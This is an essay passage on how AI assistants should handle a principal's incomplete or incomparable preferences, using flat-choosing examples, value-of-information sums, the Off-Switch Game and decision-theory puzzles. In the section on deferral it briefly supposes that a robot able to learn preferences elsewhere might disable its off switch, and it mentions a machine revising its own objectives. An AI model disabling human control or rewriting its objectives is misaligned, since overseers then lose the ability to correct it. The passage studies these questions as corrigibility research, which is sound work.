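Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models. A chatbot asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text, and has no seafood, weather or savings of its own at stake. Wang thinks that training a model to pursue several goals, such as accuracy and safety, doesn't help, because developers settle the trade-offs during training when they combine the goals into a single reward.

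A language model might still label hard choices without making them. Given descriptions of two flats, it could predict whether people would prefer one, be indifferent, or find them incomparable. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but not in practice, mainly because reliable labels would be hard to collect. Even a successful labeller would only predict how people commonly respond, which Wang considers very different from deliberating about the objectives and how the options compare.

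For an assistant, a prediction might be enough, since its task is to find out what its principal prefers. The bigger problem is that such a labeller would predict how people respond in general. Most people might find it hard to choose between careers in law and music, but a particular principal may have wanted to be a clarinettist since age nine. The assistant could use a general label to decide where to expect gaps, then check by asking its principal about small improvements.

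Language models may also help to spot indecision in what a principal says. Flanigan and Si used one, alongside human coding, to find signs of it in the kidney interviews. But a principal who is waiting to see the heating bills may hedge as much as one whose preferences have a gap, so the assistant would still have to ask why the principal was hesitating.

Wang reviews existing studies and concludes that none shows that a language model can identify incomparable options. Some assume complete preferences, while studies of dilemmas look at which option a model picks. Maarten Buyl and colleagues study when a model needs discretion, and define these cases by conflicts between its principles. But principles can conflict even when the options are comparable. A principle of maximising apples and one of maximising oranges can conflict over two bundles of fruit even if the shopper is exactly indifferent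 between them.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how accurately language models solve problems about preferences in markets of different sizes. On the hardest tasks, only one of four models, GPT-5.2, had more than trivial accuracy on the problems that had a solution. A model could do well on such problems without being able to recognise when a person has no preference. A more direct test would be to have people compare pairs of options before and after small improvements, and check whether a model could predict from the descriptions which pairs they would still leave unranked.

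Flanigan and Si propose a more limited role for language models. The language model would ask people to describe their priorities in their own words and to explain their answers to particular comparisons. A separate, explicit model would store the priorities, their weights and the areas of conflict, so people could check whether the system had understood them. Translating words into numbers could introduce errors, and Flanigan and Si say the procedure still needs testing with real people. But the procedure would provide the labels that the Gaussian-process method lacks, and a principal could tell the assistant that it had mistaken a missing heating bill for a conflict between beauty and money.

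## Why does each call for a different response?

An assistant that can't rank two flats could ask its principal, arrange a viewing, pick a flat itself or hand over the decision. The best response depends on why it can't rank them. A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the choice by enough to outweigh the trouble of asking, but a principal with a preference gap has no ranking to report.

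### What a question is worth

Suppose the principal prefers one of the flats, and getting it is worth 10 units more to them than getting the other. The assistant thinks each flat is equally likely to be the preferred one. If it picks now, it has a 50% chance of picking the wrong flat, so the principal loses 5 units on average. A correct answer from the principal would prevent that loss. If answering takes time and patience worth 1 unit to the principal, asking leaves them 5 − 1 = 4 units better off on average.

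Decision theorists call the 5 units the value of information, and it falls as the assistant becomes more certain. If the assistant is 80% sure that its principal prefers the beautiful flat, picking that flat loses only 2 units on average, so asking yields a net gain of 1. At 90% the net gain is zero, and beyond that the assistant should sign the lease without asking.

Now suppose there is a probability g that the principal has a gap. In that case, no ranking exists that could have improved the assistant's pick. The principal may still reply "the beautiful one", but the reply is a new decision, not a report of a preference they already had. If we set no value on that decision, asking gains

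5 × (1 − g) − 1

units on average, which is positive only when g is below 0.8.

Many people value making such decisions themselves. If the principal values it at v units, the average gain from asking rises by v × g, and once v is at least 1, asking never loses on average, however likely a gap is. But when the principal has a gap, the assistant is offering them a decision rather than collecting information, so it has no reason to ask again to check that the answer was right.

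A principal who has a preference but hasn't discovered it needs a different response. Their guess would be right half the time, no more often than the assistant's. Suppose a trial week in each flat would reveal the preference, at a total loss of 3 units. The trials gain 5 − 3 = 2 units if there is a preference to discover, and lose 3 if there is a gap, which they would leave unchanged. They are worth arranging only if the chance of an undiscovered preference is above 60%.

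An indifferent principal needs neither questions nor trials. The assistant can take whichever flat is easier to arrange, and any discount settles the matter.

### Two costly mistakes

An assistant that mistakes incomparability for a preference it hasn't learned yet may keep asking until its principal picks a flat, then record that choice as a preference.

Suppose every weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for the principal, as in the earlier example. When pressed to choose, they take the beautiful flat (10, 0) over a much cheaper one, (0, 14), and the assistant infers a weight of about 0.59. The harm is easy to miss because that weight is permissible, so following it won't lead the assistant to a flat that its principal likes less than the alternative. But the assistant now believes it knows the answer, so it stops asking and treats one arbitrary pick as a policy. Given the same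 choice again, the principal might have settled on 0.42, which is also permissible. At that weight, the beautiful flat scores 4.2 and the cheap one 8.1.

The opposite mistake is to treat a preference the assistant hasn't learned as permission to pick freely. In the first example, this loses 5 units on average, which the assistant could have prevented by asking a question that loses only 1. The mistake is also hard to detect afterwards, because the principal moves in, never sees the other flat again and has no reason to complain. The picks aren't necessarily random either. An assistant that takes the first flat on the list gives landlords a reason to pay for the top position.

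For a single large decision, picking freely is usually the worse mistake. If a gap and a preference are equally likely, picking without asking loses 2.5 units on average, while asking loses 1. But for a small decision, such as one between two brands of washing-up liquid with only 1 unit at stake, a perfect answer is worth at most half a unit, so the assistant should pick one even if it is sure that its principal has a preference. It also matters whether the principal can reverse the choice, since a lease may last a year, while a bottle of washing-up liquid soon runs out.

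### What to ask when the cause is unclear

An assistant will often be unsure which case it is in. "Which flat do you prefer?" is a poor first question because it invites a principal who can't rank the flats to make up a preference. To decide what to do next, the assistant could instead ask whether the principal already leans towards one, needs to find something out first, or knows enough and still can't rank the two.

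| What the principal says | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| They prefer the beautiful flat | Take it and record the preference |
| The flats are level, and €20 off either would settle it | Take whichever is easier to arrange |
| They need to see the heating bills | Get the bills and ask again |
| They would have to live there to know | Arrange a trial if enough is at stake |
| They know enough and can't rank the flats | Try a small improvement, then ask who should choose |

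Repeating the same question soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks a gap and a preference are equally likely. A principal with a preference reports it 80% of the time and otherwise says "I can't say", while a principal with a gap always says "I can't say". The first question gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 1 unit on average. If the answer is "I can't say", the probability of a gap rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Asking again would then gain at most 0.17 × 0.8 × 5, or about 0.7 units, which is less than the 1 unit subtracted for asking. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who couldn't report a preference the first time may well be unable to report it when asked again.

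At that point the assistant should instead ask whether the principal wants to choose or would rather leave the choice to the assistant. This question is useful whether the principal has a gap in their preferences or a preference they haven't discovered. The principal might also give a standing instruction, such as "if I can't rank them, take the cheaper one". The assistant can follow this without further questions, but it should record it as an instruction, not as evidence that the principal cares more about money.

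A principal has no reason to invent a ranking for an assistant that serves them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that answering honestly is the principal's best policy in a model where they can report that they can't separate two options. The company behind the assistant may have other incentives. The paper describes a "corporate" strategy of proposing whatever the principal is most likely to accept, which leads to many rounds of messages. It also notes that companies charging by use profit from frequent interaction. The 1-unit penalty for asking a question should therefore measure the burden on the principal, not the company.

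### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

The value of information can also give a machine a reason to accept human control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan with an unknown value U to the human, and being switched off is worth 0. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth the average of U.
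- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case.

Waiting for the principal's verdict is never worse than going ahead or doing nothing, and it is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the principal has provisionally agreed to take the cheap flat, and the assistant is considering cancelling that agreement and signing for the beautiful one. The change is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Going ahead or doing nothing is worth 0 on average, but waiting is worth 5. That is the value of information from the first example, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has a negative expected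 value.

The result depends on the human choosing well. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For the flats, let q be the probability that the beautiful flat is the better one, with q at least 0.5, and let e be the probability that the principal chooses wrongly. Signing the lease is worth 10 × (2q − 1), waiting is worth 10 × (q − e), and the difference is

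10 × ((1 − q) − e).

So the assistant should wait only if it is more likely to be wrong than its principal is.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon rebuild the game around learning from preferences. The principal first sends the assistant a set of comparisons, and the assistant then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or defers. Their Proposition 1 covers principals with one utility, and Proposition 5 covers principals with several. When there are several, one action beats another only if it does better on the utilities taken together, without trading one off against another.

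| Principal | Assistant | One utility (Proposition 1) | Several utilities (Proposition 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | Certain | Deferring ties with the best action | No action beats deferring |
| Makes errors | Certain | Deferring is never best | Another action always beats deferring |
| Makes no errors | Uncertain | Deferring is always best | No action beats deferring |
| Makes errors | Uncertain | Depends on the numbers | Depends on the case |

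The second row shows why an assistant needs to represent its own uncertainty. If it is certain which option is better, an error-prone principal can only make things worse.

The paper checks Proposition 1 with 1,000 simulations. Each generated a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons, which four learners used to choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. One learner kept only the single best-fitting utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. The other three kept a distribution over utility functions, each calculated in a different way, and made fairly similar decisions. The simulations confirm that the mathematics works with real learning methods, but every simulated principal had a complete ranking, so they don't test what happens when a principal's ranking has a gap.

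Even a small penalty for communicating changes the first row. An assistant that is certain of its principal's preferences then never defers, even to a principal who makes no errors, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. The authors conclude that people who value supervising an assistant shouldn't penalise it for sending messages. But messages take up people's time, and an assistant that ignored this would ask about matters as minor as washing-up liquid.

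### When there is nothing left to learn

Deferring for information becomes less valuable as the assistant learns. In the flats example, deferring is worth 5 units when the assistant is 50% sure, 0.5 when it is 95% sure and 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, with the incentive to defer falling to zero as the curve narrows.

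Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. A robot with too much doubt is ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The paper's model also makes the human the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the human's preferences elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, find out what it needed and then decide. Similarly, an assistant that could infer its principal's preference from their old messages would have less reason to ask.

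When options are genuinely incomparable, and the assistant knows that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, learning more about its principal's preferences won't help it choose. If it should still defer, the reason must be that the decision belongs to the principal.

Proposition 5 doesn't provide that reason. Suppose the principal has the cheap flat (0, 10) and the assistant proposes the beautiful one (10, 0). In the model, the principal switches only if the new option is better, so deferring leads to (0, 10), while signing the new lease leads to (10, 0). Neither result is better than the other, so the proposition allows deferring but gives no reason against signing the lease without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon say that their results match those for a single utility only where one action is strictly better. Otherwise the actions are incomparable, and their robot remains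 undecided and does nothing.

Letting the principal report a gap still removes a bad reason for ignoring them. A principal with a gap can look error-prone when forced to choose, as the earlier example showed. An assistant that is certain of its estimates will then never defer to them, by Proposition 1.

The right response is different if the principal declines to choose because the options are too similar to tell apart. The paper models this case with one utility and a small penalty for leaving the choice unresolved. If the assistant knows which option is slightly better, such as which of two apparently identical flats has thicker walls, it does better by choosing than by deferring. If the principal has a gap between the flats instead, neither is better, so the assistant can't have this knowledge.

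### Who should settle a hard choice?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues more directly for leaving the decision to people. She accepts that machines will make more and more choices for us, and proposes designing them to recognise hard choices, meaning those between options that are on a par, and then to stop and wait for a human. She thinks that how the options relate to each other never makes a coin flip permissible in a hard choice, but doesn't rule one out when the options are merely uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate.

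People can change how the options compare by committing to one. In an example from the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Tom, Dick and Harry start out on a par as possible partners. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend their life with, but if they only drift into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the other two. A machine might predict that commitment, but it can't commit on the person's behalf.

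Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that its principal would settle on the beautiful flat. The information in the answer is worth 0.5 units and asking loses 1, so on those numbers the assistant shouldn't ask. On Chang's view it should ask anyway, because correctly predicting that someone would commit doesn't make the commitment for them.

Her view of coin flips concerns only how the options relate to each other, so it doesn't justify flipping a coin when a quick question would reveal the principal's preference. She also gives opposite advice for parity and incomparability, which is a bigger difficulty because a principal might describe both in the same words. An assistant that can't distinguish them could ask the principal to decide in either case, which would take one question.

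Wang doubts that people should always take over. A self-driving car that handed back every hard choice would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous, and the same is probably true of algorithmic trading. People have also long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't identify incomparable options. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for a choice like the one Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced, between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The machine could also resolve the choice by revising its own objectives, but Wang warns that this could make them harder to keep aligned with ours.

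These objections are weak when someone is choosing a flat, since people usually have days to decide and then live with the result for a year or more. They are much stronger when a machine has to decide in a fraction of a second, but people could set the rule for those decisions in advance.

### Why not just average?

An engineer might object that the assistant doesn't need to know whether the range represents ignorance or a gap in the principal's preferences. It has to choose eventually, so it could average each flat's score over every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and take the flat with the higher average.

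A respectable argument supports this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent unsure of its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average one. But this result assumes that the agent can't learn more about the rewards, which isn't true of an assistant that can ask questions.

The table compares averaging with unanimity as flat A, the beautiful one, becomes both more beautiful and cheaper. The last column shows the average gain from learning the principal's weight before choosing, assuming the principal has one exact weight that is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

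| Improvement to A | A's lead over B | Average lead | Averaging | Unanimity | Gain from learning the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to +2 | 0 | Tie | Unranked | 0.5 |
| 0.1 points | −1.9 to +2.1 | 0.1 | A | Unranked | 0.45 |
| 1 point | −1 to +3 | 1 | A | Unranked | 0.13 |
| 3 points | +1 to +5 | 3 | A | A | 0 |

If the principal has an exact weight but the assistant can't reach the principal to ask, averaging is the right method. It also does reasonably well if there is a gap, because it always produces a decision, the decision doesn't change from one day to the next, and the chosen flat never scores lower than another at every permissible weight. Unanimity leaves the first three rows unranked, so the assistant needs another rule if it has to act.

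However, the assistant can't use averaging to decide whether to ask. If it replaces the range with a single weight of 0.5 before considering a question, it will calculate that no answer could change its choice. In the first row, it would give up half a point. The learner in the simulations that never deferred had the same problem. The assistant could keep the whole range until it decides whether to ask, but then it has to know what the range means. If the range represents ignorance, an answer is worth up to half a point. If it represents a gap, there is no exact weight to learn, and an assistant that overlooks this will keep asking questions to find one.

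Averaging also makes the slightest improvement decisive. An improvement of 0.1 points puts A ahead, and so would one of 0.001. If the landlord of the beautiful flat added a doormat, an averaging assistant would sign the lease. That is sensible if the two flats are exactly tied, but a principal with a gap would say the doormat doesn't settle anything. Unanimity likewise doesn't put A ahead until the improvement exceeds 2 points.

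Finally, the average depends on which scale we use. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a point of beauty is worth between 0.67 and 1.5 points of cheapness. If we treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the average is 1.08, and the beautiful flat wins. But a point of cheapness is also worth between 0.67 and 1.5 points of beauty, and if we average those rates instead, the cheap flat wins. A few more answers would make this choice of scale unimportant if the principal has an exact weight. But if they have a gap, the assistant's ranking will depend on its designer's arbitrary choice no matter how many questions the principal answers.

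### Taking the sugar

*Take the sugar*, by the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010), provides a harder test for unanimity. It considers preferences that are "insensitive to mild sweetening", the pattern behind the small-improvement test. Someone has no preference between A and B, and slightly improving either one, to A+ or B+, doesn't create a preference.

Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening adds a coin toss. In a version with flats, two sealed envelopes each hold a lease. A fair coin has decided which envelope holds the lease for the beautiful flat and which holds the lease for the cheap one. The lease on the left comes with a small discount, worth 0.1 points whichever flat it is for. Should the principal take the left envelope?

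The argument for taking the left envelope is that both envelopes offer the same chance of each flat, and the left one adds a discount. But the principal also knows that they wouldn't prefer the left one if they could see inside. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, it is between B+ and A. They have no preference in either case.

Hare's answer is to take the sugar. His rule, prospectism, allows an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one way of completing the person's ranking. In the flats example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one completion. At a weight of w, the left envelope is worth

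½ × (10w + 0.1) + ½ × (10 − 10w + 0.1) = 5.1,

and the right one is worth 5. The weight cancels out, so the left envelope wins at every weight. Unanimity therefore gives the same answer as averaging, which makes it less indecisive than it first appears.

Once someone opens the envelopes, an averaging assistant still takes the lease on the left, but with unanimity the preference for the left disappears whichever lease is inside. Under unanimity, then, the principal would start out preferring the left envelope while knowing that they would stop preferring it as soon as they looked. The best argument for averaging is that it avoids this change.

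Someone who believes in gaps can reply that the principal preferred the left envelope for its better chances, and that once it is open, no chances remain to compare. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove every difficulty. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result, on which no decision theory for people with such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible conditions. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) defends a refinement of Hare's rule that uses all the coherent ways to complete a person's ranking. So allowing for gaps creates theoretical problems, and theorists disagree about how best to handle them.

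The puzzle also affects when an assistant should consult its principal. While the envelopes are sealed, the assistant can take the left one without asking, even if it is certain that its principal has a gap in their preferences, because every permissible weight favours the left one. Once the envelopes are open, the principal may want to choose, and a discount worth a tenth of a point is a poor reason for the assistant to choose for them.
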